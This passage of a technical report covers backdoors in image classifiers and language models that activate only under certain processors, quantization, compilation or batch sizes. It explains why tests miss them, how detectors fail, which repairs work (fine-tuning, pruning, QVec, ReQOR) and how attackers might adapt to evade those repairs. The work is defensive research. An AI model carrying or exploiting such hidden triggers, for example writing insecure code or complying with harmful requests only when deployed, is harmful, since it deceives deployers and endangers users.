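Tests can miss a backdoor if their configuration only resembles the deployed one. Möller and colleagues took models with backdoors built for float32 and ran them in mixed precision, which does part of the arithmetic in 16 bits. The two GPUs then disagreed about the chosen photograph in only about 25% of cases for ViT, 20% for EfficientNet and 10% for ResNet. A team that tests in mixed precision and serves in float32 would miss most of these backdoors, even if it tested the right photograph.

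The record therefore needs more detail than a purchasing list:

| Setting | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model file | Cryptographic hash of the file the server loads, after any conversion |
| Number format | Format of weights, intermediate values and sums; whether TF32 or mixed precision is on; how the software chooses quantization scales |
| Software | Versions of the framework, compiler, libraries and driver; compiler options; saved kernel choices |
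| Processor | Exact model, and whether it is a virtual partition |
| Batches | Permitted sizes, padding rule, and any batch settings that came from the supplier |

Padding is an easily overlooked serving setting: the server adds blank tokens to the shorter texts in a batch so that all the texts have the same length. *Same Text, Different Prediction* measured how much padding and other serving settings affect the predictions of text classifiers that nobody had tampered with. The researchers trained 180 classifiers, kept the 158 that clearly beat guessing, and compared their labels before and after each change in settings.

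| Change | Labels changed, average | Labels changed, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Padding to the longest text in the batch instead of a fixed length | 10.3% | 67.1% |
| float32 to bfloat16 | 1.6% | 40.4% |
| float32 on a GPU to 8-bit integers on a CPU | 1.5% | 38.6% |
| Batch size | 0.02% | 5.2% |

Padding changed labels only in classifiers built on GPT-2, a language model that has a separate set of learned numbers for each position in a text. Padding on the left moves the real words to later positions, so the model receives a different input. Classifiers built on BERT, which were padded on the right, kept all their labels.

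A model tested on one text at a time can give different results than it would on a busy server, which processes texts in batches. Replaying recorded traffic in realistic batches gives results closer to what users will get.

### Comparing labels and logits

Before comparing two configurations, the tester should run each one twice. In the text-classifier study, repeated runs with identical settings gave bit-identical output on all the hardware the team tried. If the outputs differ between repeats, the software is probably choosing different kernels each time, and the tester needs to make it use the same ones before comparing configurations.

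The number of disagreements to expect depends on what changes. When Chen and colleagues compiled clean float32 models, at most six labels in 10,000 changed. In experiments by Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, converting a model to 8 bits changed between 2.7% and 8.0% of labels, which would mean 270 to 800 disagreements in a test of 10,000 images. A tester can't investigate that many with equal care, so it helps to sort them by margin.

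Rounding usually changes a label only when the top two classes were nearly tied. In the text-classifier study, neither switching to bfloat16 nor moving to an 8-bit CPU version changed any label whose logit margin was at least 4, in 3.65 million comparisons. If a road-sign classifier goes from a confident "stop" to a confident "speed limit", ordinary rounding is an unlikely cause. The change doesn't prove there is a backdoor, though, because padding changed 363 of about 121,000 labels with margins that large, and a compiler bug or a different way of resizing images could also change confident labels.

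Changing one setting at a time narrows down the cause. When the text-classifier team moved models from a GPU to a CPU without quantizing them, no label changed in 256 comparisons. Quantizing to 8 bits on the same device changed the label in 3 of 640. These numbers are small, but they suggest that quantization caused most of the changes when the team did both. Disagreements that all change the same class into the same other class are also worth tracing, even if each margin is modest.

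Logits matter as well as labels because many systems act on a score, for example by blocking a message if its score exceeds 0.8. Switching the text classifiers to bfloat16 changed 3.1% of decisions based on such thresholds.

A comparison can also show no disagreements because the test is broken. The text-classifier team tried one remedy that almost eliminated disagreements caused by padding, but five of the fifteen models then gave the same class for every input. The team recommends checking that predictions remain accurate and varied, and including a control known to produce disagreements. For two GPUs, the control could be an image deliberately adjusted until an untampered model labels it differently on each.

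### What a clean result proves

Suppose that a share p of the inputs a service receives would get different labels in the two configurations. The probability that n randomly chosen inputs show no disagreement is

(1 − p)^n

Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that is still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

For 10,000 inputs, p is about 0.03%. At that rate, a service that labels a million pictures a day could still change up to 300 of those labels. The calculation is valid only if the test inputs are a random sample of what the service will receive, so a test on 10,000 sunny photographs gives little information about pictures taken at night.

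The same formula gives the number of inputs a test needs. If a backdoor changes the label on 1% of ordinary inputs, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected input.

Random testing is unlikely to catch an attack that depends on one chosen picture. If the attacker picks it from ten billion possible photographs, a random test of 10,000 has a one-in-a-million chance of including it. Testing a million raises the chance to only one in 10,000. Möller and colleagues took their targets from the ImageNet training set, so running that whole set on both GPUs would have found them, but a real attacker could use a photograph that nobody else has.

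Tests on ordinary images can also miss a backdoor that needs a trigger in the input. Chen and colleagues' backdoored models gave almost all ordinary images the same label after compilation as before, and so did clean models. Testing more such images wouldn't help, because the backdoor does nothing without its trigger.

| Backdoor | Would testing ordinary inputs in both configurations reveal it? |
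|---|---|
| Quantized classifier that fails in general or on one class | Yes, if the tester measures accuracy for each class |
| Quantized language model that misbehaves without a trigger phrase | Yes, if the tests cover the affected subject |
| Language model triggered by the platform | Yes, if safety tests run on the target platform |
| Classifier triggered by compilation or large batches together with a pattern | Probably not, unless the tester knows the pattern |
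| Classifier that mislabels a few chosen pictures | Only if the test includes one of them |

For language models, the tester should compare how often each configuration behaves badly rather than whether their outputs match. *Same Text, Different Prediction* reports a small experiment in which GPT-2 continued three prompts at batch sizes of 1 and 32. In bfloat16, the two runs chose different tokens within the first 14 steps for all three prompts, and between 91 and 119 of the 128 tokens differed. Once one token differs, the model is continuing a different text. Nearly every long answer from a model without a backdoor could therefore fail a word-for-word comparison, but a rise in insecure code from 16% to 49%, as in FloatDoor, would still stand out.

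### Searching for near-ties

To find disagreements between configurations without relying on random inputs, an auditor can adjust an image until its two highest logits are nearly tied, then check whether the configurations label it differently.

This search also succeeds on models without a backdoor. Chen and colleagues found label changes in 31 of 100 popular public models. Zhang and colleagues report that their version of the search always found images that distinguished one number format from another on the same GPU. If one in 100 downloaded models had a backdoor, and the search succeeded on all of those and on 31% of the rest, only about 3% of the models it flagged would have a backdoor.

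The auditor should record each picture's margin before the search starts, because a near-tie is more informative on an unaltered picture. The search is less suited to the compiler backdoor because it looks for a tie between two classes rather than a patch that forces many different images into one class.

A tester could also paste the pattern from a suspicious image onto other images. If the deployed model gives most of them the same label and the checked model doesn't, a planted backdoor becomes much more likely. Natural near-ties shouldn't carry over to other images, although no published test has established how reliably this method distinguishes them from backdoors.

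### Backdoor detectors on quantized models

Backdoor detectors designed for float32 models can stop working after quantization, which makes the deployed version harder to test. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) planted an ordinary backdoor, triggered by a small white square, in two ResNet-18 classifiers. They ran five detectors on each model in three formats.

| Format | Detections | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | Traffic-sign accuracy | Traffic-sign attack success |
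|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 2 of 10 | 90.8% | 99.8% | 96.0% | 99.4% |
| 8-bit | 0 of 10 | 90.8% | 99.8% | 96.0% | 99.4% |
| 4-bit, simulated | 1 of 10 | 52.7% | 91.0% | 95.6% | 99.3% |

All three detections came from Neural Cleanse, which looks for a class that the model can be made to predict with an unusually small change to the input. On the float32 CIFAR-10 model, the change for the attacker's class was 215.6 in size, against a median of 282.1 over all classes. On the 8-bit model, the size was 27.9 for every class, so no class stood out.

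Pandey and Ye think the coarse steps of the quantized weights left the search without a useful direction. A simpler explanation is that the search received no gradient from the classifier, because PyTorch's 8-bit layers don't support gradient calculation. The search would then have responded only to its penalty on large changes, which is the same for every class. By default, the PyTorch function they used converts only linear and recurrent layers. A standard ResNet-18 has just one linear layer, so the function would have converted only that layer, which would also explain why accuracy and attack success stayed the same to the first decimal place.

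If that explanation is right, the 8-bit result shows a fault in how the detector was connected to the model, and a deployer can work around it by copying the rounded weights back into a float32 model, which supports gradients, and running the detector on that copy. The simulated 4-bit models worked this way, and Neural Cleanse caught the backdoor in the traffic-sign version. It missed the one in the CIFAR-10 version, but that model's accuracy had dropped to 52.7%, so few people would deploy it. Such a copy keeps the rounding of the weights but not necessarily that of intermediate values. An emulator such as the one Ma and colleagues built can reproduce both.

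The other four detectors found nothing even in float32, so their failure at 8 bits is little evidence of how quantization affects detection. Three of them look for poisoned or triggered examples but were given only clean data. The study also covers one attack and one network design, and Pandey and Ye did not tune the detector settings.

Researchers recommend running detectors on the float32 model before quantization and also testing the exact configuration that will serve users. A deployer needs both, since the float32 scan will miss a backdoor that stays dormant until quantization.

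### Rechecking close decisions in service

Testing before deployment can't include inputs an attacker has yet to send, but a server can check some of them as they arrive. *Same Text, Different Prediction* tested a scheme in which the server first classifies a text quickly. If the margin is small, the server recomputes the result in one fixed setting and returns that instead.

The margin here is the difference between the two highest probabilities, and the deviation is half the sum of the absolute changes in all the class probabilities. As with logits, a label cannot change if its margin is more than twice the deviation. The deviation isn't available in advance, so the server uses a fixed cutoff for the margin.

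The team first tried this on 375 label changes that different batch sizes had caused in bfloat16:

| Predictions recomputed | Label changes caught |
|---|---|
| 7.1% | 95.2% |
| 10.8% | 99.2% |
| 13.8% | 100% |

These figures are optimistic because the team chose the cutoffs using the same 375 changes. In a fairer test, they set the cutoff on 547 texts and applied it to 1,274 others. The server classified texts in bfloat16 in batches of 32 and recomputed close decisions one at a time in float32. This caught all 44 label changes but required recomputing 22.45% of the texts. With only 44 cases, the true share of missed changes could be as high as 6.6%. Under a second rule, for decisions that depended on a score of 0.8, the server recomputed 4% of the texts and caught 18 of 21 changes.

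Nobody has tested this scheme on deliberate backdoors, and it would probably work against only some of them. It is most likely to work against the processor backdoor of Möller and colleagues, since the chosen photograph has a tiny margin on both GPUs. The server would have to recompute the result on a different processor. Their attacks all used a batch size of one, so rerunning the photograph alone on the production GPU could recreate the conditions the attacker prepared for. An attacker could also disguise the small margin by scaling up the logits.

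Backdoors that enlarge the numerical difference inside the network would mostly escape detection, because their final margins can be large. Image classifiers trained to misbehave after quantization would mostly escape for the same reason.

The server could also cover these cases by recomputing a random share of requests in the checked configuration, whatever their margin. If it rechecks 1% of requests, it has a 1% chance of catching an attack that uses a single request and a 95% chance of catching one that uses 300. This works only if the backdoor is inactive in the checked configuration, and it is better at revealing a repeated attack than at stopping the first attempt.

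### When someone else runs the model

A deployer who rents computing from a cloud provider may not know which processor serves the model. Tests sent through the service run on the provider's equipment, but the provider can later move the model to a different GPU or number format. Zhang and colleagues developed a way to infer such details from the model's outputs.

For language models, a tester asks the model to produce random words and collects the scores of the 256 most likely tokens at each step. The tester splits each score into its sign, exponent and fraction, because different configurations leave different patterns in those bits. A simple classifier, trained on outputs from known machines, then guesses which configuration produced a new set of scores.

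Identifying the machine running a model works best if the deployer knows the model and can run it on rented examples of each candidate machine. With Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and colleagues distinguished 18 combinations of GPU, 16-bit format and attention kernel with 83.9% accuracy, compared with 5.6% for guessing. They identified the bfloat16 combinations correctly every time, while accuracy for the float16 combinations averaged about 68%. A more realistic test with SGLang, a program for serving language models, reached 99.1% accuracy over 16 combinations, and a similar test with chips from Amazon, AMD and Nvidia reached 96.4%.

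Accuracy is much lower when the provider keeps the model secret. When the method was trained on some language models and tested on others, it picked the correct number format out of four in 22.7% to 60.3% of cases, while guessing would give 25%. For image classifiers, Zhang and colleagues report 100% accuracy in distinguishing an A100 from two older GPUs, but they tested on the same images they had used for training.

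The method can also only match a machine to a list of known configurations, so it may give a wrong answer for a machine that isn't on the list. The batch size has to match too, and the customer of a shared service usually can't control it. A provider who wants to hide the hardware could randomly flip bits in the returned scores.

Often the deployer only needs to know whether the configuration has changed since the last test. To check, the deployer can save the exact scores for a few fixed inputs and resubmit them every day. Small differences may come only from changing batch sizes, but a lasting shift at times of low traffic is a reason to ask the provider what changed and to repeat the tests.

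## Repairing the model before deployment

Testing can miss a backdoor that needs one particular photograph or an unknown patch. A deployer can still disable many such backdoors by slightly altering the model or its inputs, even without knowing whether the model has one. The alteration has to destroy the trigger without reducing accuracy too much or requiring too much extra memory or time.

### Fine-tuning and noise against a near-tie

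The processor backdoor of Möller and colleagues works because the model's top two logits for one photograph differ by as little as the rounding difference between two GPUs. Almost any change to the weights moves the logits by more than that. For example, if the "stop" logit is 8.000001 and the "speed limit" logit is 8.000000, an update that lowers "stop" by 0.002 and raises "speed limit" by 0.001 puts "speed limit" ahead by about 0.003, and both GPUs then choose it.

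Möller and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored models on ordinary images, drawing 256 at random from the ImageNet training set at each step. The table shows the share of backdoors that still produced different labels on the two GPUs.

| Model | After one step | After two steps | After three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 5.98% | 2.24% | 0.62% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.34% | 0.11% | 0.22% |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 0.00% | 0.20% | 0.00% |

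The training set has about 1.28 million images, so a batch has only a 0.02% chance of including the chosen photograph. The repair therefore doesn't depend on the deployer having that photograph. Three steps take very little computation, but Möller and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the repaired models, so a deployer should run the model on the test set again afterwards.

These figures count disagreements between GPUs, not wrong labels, so a repaired model may give the attacker's label on both machines, as in the example. Even then, the attacker loses the main benefit of a processor trigger, because the error also appears on the workstation.

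Adding noise to the inputs also works once the noise exceeds the roughly 1,000 float32 steps that these backdoors tolerate. One step, called a unit in the last place (ULP), is about 0.00000006 for values just above 0.5. Even 10,000 ULPs is 0.0006 there, less than a sixth of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so effective noise would be invisible and should barely reduce accuracy. But the photograph stays close to the decision boundary, and fresh noise on every request could change its label from one request to the next. Möller and colleagues recommend changing the model instead.

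### When the model has learned a malicious response

That backdoor consists entirely of a near-tie. The platform-triggered and optimization-triggered backdoors in language models have two parts: a numerical signal that differs between machines or execution modes, and a learned response to that signal. A repair can destroy the signal but leave the response in place.

Loose and colleagues tried to break FloatDoor by changing the weights of a backdoored version of Qwen3-4B. This version begins each reply with one invisible character on an H200 GPU and another on an H100. They counted the prompts for which both GPUs produced their intended characters.

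| Change to the weights | Right character on both GPUs | Change in MMLU, points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – |
| Smallest 10% set to zero | 0% | 0.0 |
| Smallest 30% set to zero | 0.5% | −4.1 |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.00001 | 39% | −0.1 |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.0003 | 65% | −0.2 |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.001 | 11% | −0.4 |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.003 | 1% | −4.4 |

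Pruning 10% of the weights broke the signal with almost no harm to the model. The signal begins in the early layers, which the attacker has to leave unchanged, and pruning changes them. Adding random noise can also break the signal, but much less reliably. At the smallest noise level, the result had a standard deviation of 46 points over three runs, so the signal must have persisted in some runs and disappeared in others.

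The 0% score suggests that both GPUs now produce the same character, or neither. If each GPU picked one of the two characters at random, both would be right for about a quarter of the prompts. Pruning the version of FloatDoor that writes insecure code could similarly result in insecure code on every machine, but Loose and colleagues did not test this. A deployer who prunes a model should therefore repeat the safety tests afterwards, because they may now reveal behaviour that previously appeared only on the target platform.

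The attack of Wang and colleagues, which needs both a trigger word and optimized execution, shows that a learned response can remain after its signal is gone. They added small random numbers to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input words. With the trigger word present, this cut the share of attacker's answers from 85.0% to 47.1% in compiled models but raised it from about 11% to 38% in ordinary execution. The noise removed most of the difference between the two modes, but the model still often gave the attacker's answer in both.

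The gates that Wang and colleagues edited could explain this. Suppose a gate opens only for positive values and receives −0.4 in ordinary execution but +0.4 after compilation. Noise that randomly adds or subtracts 1 will open it half the time in either mode. Raising the numerical precision worked no better, since compiled models still gave the attacker's answer 77.1% of the time. The effect of noise also varied widely between models, cutting this rate from 92% to 25% in Llama-3.2-3B but only from 79% to 78% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In Mistral-7B, noise lowered accuracy on prompts without the trigger word from 100% to 83%.

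Fine-tuning acts directly on the model's response. Wang and colleagues retrained the later layers on a small trusted dataset with correct answers, then measured how often the attacker's answer remained. The averages for CUDA Graphs and quantization are calculated from their results for each model.

| Optimization | Average over seven models | Worst model |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation with Inductor | 0.6% | 2% |
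| CUDA Graphs | 4.6% | 12.8% |
| 8-bit quantization | 23.9% | 49.7% |

The abstract gives only the 2% figure, which applies to Inductor. Llama-3.1-8B had the worst result under quantization. In ordinary execution, its fine-tuned version correctly answered every prompt that contained the trigger word, so a deployer who checked the repair only in that mode would think it had worked. Quantization changes the numbers far more than compilation does, which may leave a strong enough signal to activate what remains of the response.

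Even the Inductor result may overstate how well fine-tuning repairs a model. The unattacked models gave the attacker's answer about 35% of the time on these tasks, so a rate of 0.6% after fine-tuning means the models also learned to do the tasks better. The trusted examples were probably similar to the test questions. A deployer whose trusted examples cover other subjects could get a weaker repair.

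Learned responses can survive much larger disturbances than these. In *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), AI agents wrote ordinary input-triggered backdoors directly into the weights of vision-language models. One backdoored content filter kept a 100% attack success rate after rounding to 8 bits and to 4 bits, and it still handled ordinary inputs normally. In the other content filters, rounding removed the backdoor only by ruining the model. The square-triggered backdoors of Pandey and Ye also survived rounding to 4 bits, so quantizing a suspicious model is not a reliable repair.

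### Changing how the weights round

A backdoor triggered by quantization needs a different kind of repair, because the numerical change that activates it is large. Tiny random changes leave most weights on the same side of their rounding thresholds, so the repair has to move some weights across those thresholds.

Changing the direction in which a weight is rounded can undo a choice the attacker may have made, while adding little error. On a grid with a spacing of 0.5, a weight of 0.26 rounds to 0.5, with an error of 0.24. Rounding it to 0 instead gives an error of 0.26. Random noise added before quantization can change the rounding by chance, for example by moving 0.26 to 0.24. EFRAP, a 2024 defence for image classifiers, chooses rounding directions deliberately. According to Seo and colleagues, it considers both the rounding error and how well the network's internal values are preserved.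 LAC, from the same year, corrects the internal values directly, so that each layer of the quantized network stays close to its full-precision counterpart.

Yang and colleagues introduced a simpler method, QVec, in June 2026. It borrows from task arithmetic, the finding that the difference between two models' weights can represent a skill, which one can add or remove by adding or subtracting that difference. QVec treats quantization as such a skill. If W is the full-precision model and Q(W) the quantized one, then

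δ = Q(W) − W

W′ = W − α × δ

and the deployer quantizes W′ instead of W. With α = 0.3, the weight of 0.26 has a δ of 0.24 and moves to 0.188, which rounds to 0. A weight of 0.45 moves only to 0.435 and still rounds to 0.5. QVec therefore reverses the rounding of weights near a threshold and leaves the others alone. If the weights are evenly spread between grid points and the grid doesn't move, it reverses a share of α / (1 + α), or 23% for α = 0.3.

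The table shows how often Hong and colleagues' backdoor still worked after each repair in Yang and colleagues' experiments. The experiments used ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet and MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10.

| Repair | ResNet-18, 8 bits | ResNet-18, 4 bits | MobileNetV2, 8 bits | MobileNetV2, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 99.0% | 96.7% | 97.9% |
| Random noise | 4.9% | 99.2% | 34.6% | 93.3% |
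| EFRAP | 6.8% | 2.9% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| LAC | 7.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| QVec | 1.5% | 1.3% | 5.2% | 11.1% |

Random noise is an unreliable repair, and the right amount depends on the network. On CIFAR-10, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 reduced the attack success rate against an 8-bit ResNet-18 to 26%, while noise of 0.001 left it at 65%. Noise of 0.01 also reduced MobileNetV2's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet to 0.8%, close to chance for 200 classes.

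Yang and colleagues present QVec as the most consistent defence, but EFRAP and LAC did better in several of their tests and usually preserved more accuracy. On the 8-bit ResNet-18 in the table, QVec lowered accuracy from 60.3% to 56.6%, while the other two raised it slightly. QVec's advantage was clearest on an 8-bit VGG13, where the backdoor still worked 47.5% of the time after EFRAP and 0.3% after QVec. The comparison also favours QVec because, among the values of α that preserve enough accuracy, its procedure picks the one with the lowest attack success rate. Measuring that rate requires samples of the attack, which a real deployer doesn't have.

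### Restoring the full-precision output

ReQOR, which Seo and colleagues introduced in November 2026, leaves the quantized weights as they are and adds a correction to each layer's output. It needs the full-precision model and 50 harmless prompts, but no examples of the attack.

1. Run the quantized model on the prompts and record the inputs to each layer.
2. Give each recorded input to both the full-precision and the quantized version of that layer, and calculate the difference between the two outputs.
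3. Find the main directions of these differences using singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how much of the total difference they account for.
4. Restore the full-precision output along those directions only.

For a layer input z, with F and Q the full-precision and quantized versions of the layer, the repaired output is

Q(z) + P(F(z) − Q(z))

where P keeps the part of the difference that lies along the chosen directions. Suppose the full-precision layer outputs (3.0, 1.0) and the quantized one (2.2, 1.1). If the main direction is the first coordinate, the repaired layer outputs (3.0, 1.1). The deployer can store the correction as two thin matrices per layer and doesn't need to keep the full-precision model on the server.

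The choice of directions matters more than their number. In three test cases, restoring the 32 main directions reduced attack success to 0%, while restoring 32 random ones left it at between 12% and 85%. In these cases, Seo and colleagues found that the differences were larger and more concentrated in attacked models than in clean ones, which explains why restoring a few directions was enough.

The comparison of ReQOR with other repairs used four language models of 1.5 to 3 billion weights and three attacks that keep each weight inside its rounding interval. The second column gives the highest attack success rate after repair for any combination of model, attack and malicious behaviour, with each rate averaged over three number formats. The last column gives the average success rate for the attack in *Widening the Gap*, which plants very large weights. QuantGuard chooses rounding directions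 by training on harmless text, and FlipGuard alters the weights with the largest rounding errors.

| Repair | Highest remaining success rate | Change in MMLU, points | Success of the outlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 68.2% |
| Random noise of 0.001 | 10.9% | −2.7 to +0.7 | 58.7% |
| QVec | 6.2% | −11.4 to −4.9 | 65.6% |
| QuantGuard | 63.0% | −0.3 to +1.4 | 69.4% |
| FlipGuard | 33.1% | −2.9 to −0.4 | not reported |
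| ReQOR, 32 directions | 11.8% | +0.5 to +2.3 | 6.9% |
| ReQOR, all directions | 11.3% | +0.9 to +3.2 | 0.3% |

On the older attacks, random noise did about as well as ReQOR, and QVec did slightly better but greatly reduced MMLU scores. The noise level has to be right, because noise of 0.0001 left attack success rates of up to 47.6%, and noise of 0.01 severely damaged the models. A deployer who doesn't know what the attack does can't measure which level is enough.

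The methods differ much more clearly against the outlier attack. In the earlier example, a planted weight of 7 makes a neighbouring weight of 0.2 round to 0 on a grid with a spacing of 1. Noise of 0.001 can't push that weight past 0.5, and QVec moves it only to 0.26, so it still rounds to 0. A method that chooses rounding directions can only round it to 0 or 1. ReQOR stores its correction outside the grid, so it can restore most of the lost value.

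Restoring 32 directions with ReQOR increased the models' average size by about 3%, from 2.81 to 2.90 GiB. Restoring all the directions increased it to 4.90 GiB, which is still smaller than the original models' 9.74 GiB but gives up much of the space that quantization saved. ReQOR also adds two small matrix multiplications to each layer.

ReQOR copies the full-precision model's behaviour, so it can't remove faults that model already has. Seo and colleagues had to leave out the 8-bit version of one attacked Gemma model because its full-precision version already complied with 67% of harmful requests.

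### Attackers who prepare for the repair

In almost all these experiments, the attacker built the backdoor without considering the repair. A real attacker can read the same papers.

Yang and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about QVec and plants weights of about 10 in every layer to stretch the quantization grid. QVec still reduced the attack's success rate from 91.9% to 8.0% on CIFAR-10 at 8 bits, from 50.1% to 20.3% at 4 bits, and from 89.7% to 0.3% in a language model that inserts a brand name. They conclude that QVec resists a reasonably strong adaptive attacker. The image results are weak support for this, because the planted weights reduced the 8-bit classifier's accuracy from 90.2% to 61.2%, and few deployers would have accepted it. *Widening the Gap* stretches the grid in a similar way without ruining the model, and QVec barely reduced that attack's success. Seo and colleagues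 fixed α at 0.3 in their comparison, so another value might have worked better, but a deployer without attack samples would have had no way to find it.

ReQOR learns the main directions from harmless prompts, so an attacker could try to evade it by keeping the damage from quantization small on such prompts. Seo and colleagues name this as an untested case. If a backdoor also needs a trigger phrase, as in *AGENTQ*, the damage might already be small on harmless prompts because they don't contain the phrase.

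Pruning may be easy to anticipate. Loose and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who expects their countermeasures might get around them, and leave the question to future work. For instance, an attacker could set the smallest 10% of the weights to zero before recording the platforms' outputs, so that a deployer who later pruned the smallest 10% would change nothing in the early layers. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen data is harder to predict. Even if the attacker expects it, a near-tie is unlikely to survive, because the attacker would have to predict the new margin to within about a millionth.

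Fine-tuning a downloaded model for a new task may not remove a backdoor it has learned. *Durable Quantization Conditioned Misalignment Attack on Large Language Models* (Dong, Li and Guo, 2025) describes Q-Misalign, an attack in which the full-precision model refuses harmful requests but the quantized one complies. Q-Misalign combines task arithmetic with a contrastive method meant to preserve this weakness when a user fine-tunes the model before quantizing it. Hong and colleagues had already shown a simpler version of the problem in classifiers, where their backdoor survived retraining of the last layer.

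Other repairs can still work against an attack that survives fine-tuning. In tests by Seo and colleagues, quantized models attacked with Q-Misalign complied with 78% to 85% of harmful requests. After ReQOR restored all the directions, they complied with 1% to 4%, about as many as in full precision. However, Q-Misalign wasn't designed to withstand ReQOR.

The table lists the repair with the best evidence for each trigger. The entry for compiled image classifiers is an inference from how the attack works. The attack's threshold is only a step or two wide, so changing the first layers should disable it, but fine-tuning only the last layers would leave it intact. Any repair produces a new model, which the deployer needs to test again in the deployed configuration.

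| Trigger | Repair | Attack success afterwards | Cost | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor, chosen photograph | Fine-tune for a few steps on ordinary images | Under 1% after three steps | A few batches of clean data | Both machines may agree on the wrong label |
| Processor, language model | Prune 10% of the weights | 0% for the invisible character | Under 1 point on two benchmarks | The malicious response may remain, and attackers can anticipate pruning |
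| Compilation and a patch, image classifier | Fine-tune all layers | Inferred, not measured | Clean data and training time | An attacker may train for it |
| Compilation and a word, language model | Fine-tune the later layers | At most 2% | Trusted data for the right tasks | Up to 12.8% remained with CUDA Graphs |
| Quantization and a word, language model | Fine-tune the later layers | Up to 49.7% | Trusted data for the right tasks | Not a dependable repair |
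| Quantization, image classifier | EFRAP, LAC or QVec | Mostly under 10%, but 47.5% in one EFRAP test | Up to several points of accuracy | QVec's setting may need attack samples |
| Quantization alone, language model | ReQOR | At most 12% | 3% to 74% more memory | An attacker may hide the damage on harmless prompts |
| Large batches and a patch | Restore the usual expert limit and dropping order | 1% to 3% on ImageNet-100 | More computation | The supplier's code may contain other conditions |

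## Making the arithmetic agree across machines

A team has to repair each downloaded model separately, and often can't tell whether the repair worked. If all processors computed the same bits, the processor could not be a trigger in any model, because no choice of weights can make two machines classify a photograph differently if they return identical logits. The float32 attack by Möller and colleagues on ResNet-18 never worked between an A100 and its virtual partition because their logits matched.

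Software that promises "deterministic" results may offer any of three guarantees:

- One machine gives the same result when it processes the same batch again.
- One machine gives an input the same result whatever the size of the batch.
- Different processors give the same result.

Only agreement across machines stops the processor from being a trigger. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, shows how easily people confuse getting the same result on every run with getting the same result at every batch size. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on one GPU gave identical bits every time. But the first row of a matrix gave a different result when the GPU multiplied it alone instead of with the other 2,047 rows. The results differed by as much as 1,669, but each output was a sum of 4,096 products of up to a million each, so the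 difference was less than one part in a million of the products' combined size. Repeating either calculation on the same machine gives the same answer, but another GPU or version of PyTorch may give a different one.

### Batch-invariant kernels

With a large batch, a GPU kernel can assign each output to a single core, which computes the whole sum. With a small batch, there are too few outputs to keep all the cores busy, so the kernel splits each sum between several cores and combines the parts, which changes the rounding.

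A batch-invariant kernel groups the terms in the same way at every batch size, even if that leaves some cores idle. In attention layers, where the sums get longer as the text does, Thinking Machines Lab split each sum into pieces of a fixed size instead of a fixed number of pieces. An ordinary kernel might split 1,000 entries into four pieces of 250. The batch-invariant one makes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, regardless of how busy the server is.

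They tested this by sending one prompt 1,000 times to a large language model that always picked its highest-scoring token. With ordinary kernels, the model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave a birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 responses were the same.

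The kernels make the server slower. In a test with an eight-billion-weight model, the time to answer 1,000 requests rose about 62%, from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports increases of 24% to 55%, depending on the length of the text and the attention kernel. LMSYS used different workloads, so the figures aren't directly comparable. For text classifiers, *Same Text, Different Prediction* found that single inputs took almost no extra time, while large batches took 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as usual.

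Hardware support has spread quickly, though vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the documentation page for the feature, still describes it as beta. The feature now covers Nvidia GPUs from the A100 onwards, AMD's Instinct GPUs and some Intel processors, whereas an earlier edition of the page listed only Nvidia's H and B series. Huawei's Ascend chips need a separate library of operators, according to vLLM. None of this documentation guarantees that an Nvidia GPU and an AMD GPU will produce the same results.

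Batch-invariant kernels make testing more reliable, because a result from testing one input alone still holds when a busy server batches it with others. They could also help an attacker. The processor backdoor and FloatDoor were both built for a batch size of one, and an unpredictable batch size on the server might disable them. An attacker who knows that the server uses batch-invariant kernels doesn't have to worry about the batch size.

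### Computing with more digits

Higher precision reduces the differences between processors but doesn't remove them. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four language models in 12 settings that combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. On a set of competition mathematics problems, one model's accuracy had a standard deviation across the settings of 9.15 percentage points in bfloat16, 5.74 in float16 and zero in float32. On a second set of problems, the same model's accuracy still varied by 0.12 points in float32.

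Storing everything in float32 doubles the memory that a 16-bit model needs. Yuan and colleagues therefore developed LayerCast, which stores the weights in bfloat16 and converts them to float32 when a layer needs them. In a model with eight billion weights, the weights then take up 16 gigabytes instead of 32. Total memory use falls by only about 34%, because the program also stores intermediate values. The conversion is exact, so LayerCast changes the arithmetic without changing the model. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that higher precision gives no theoretical guarantee of identical results.

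Speed is a bigger problem than memory. Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, found that language models took 4.2 to 13.1 times as long per token when computing in float32. The matrix circuits that make GPUs fast need 16-bit inputs, so float32 computation must use slower circuits.

Their own method, HEAL, gets most of the benefit of float32 while using 16-bit circuits. They found that most kernels already compute their sums in float32, and lose accuracy mainly when they round the result to 16 bits for the next kernel. HEAL keeps what the rounding would discard. For example, bfloat16 rounds 1.003 to 1, so HEAL stores the remaining 0.003 as a second 16-bit number, multiplies both numbers by the weight and adds the products. It also stores some of the values used in attention as 16-bit integers, which are more precise than bfloat16 over a limited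 range. HEAL's answers were as reproducible as those computed in float32, but it adds 70% to 120% to the time per token.

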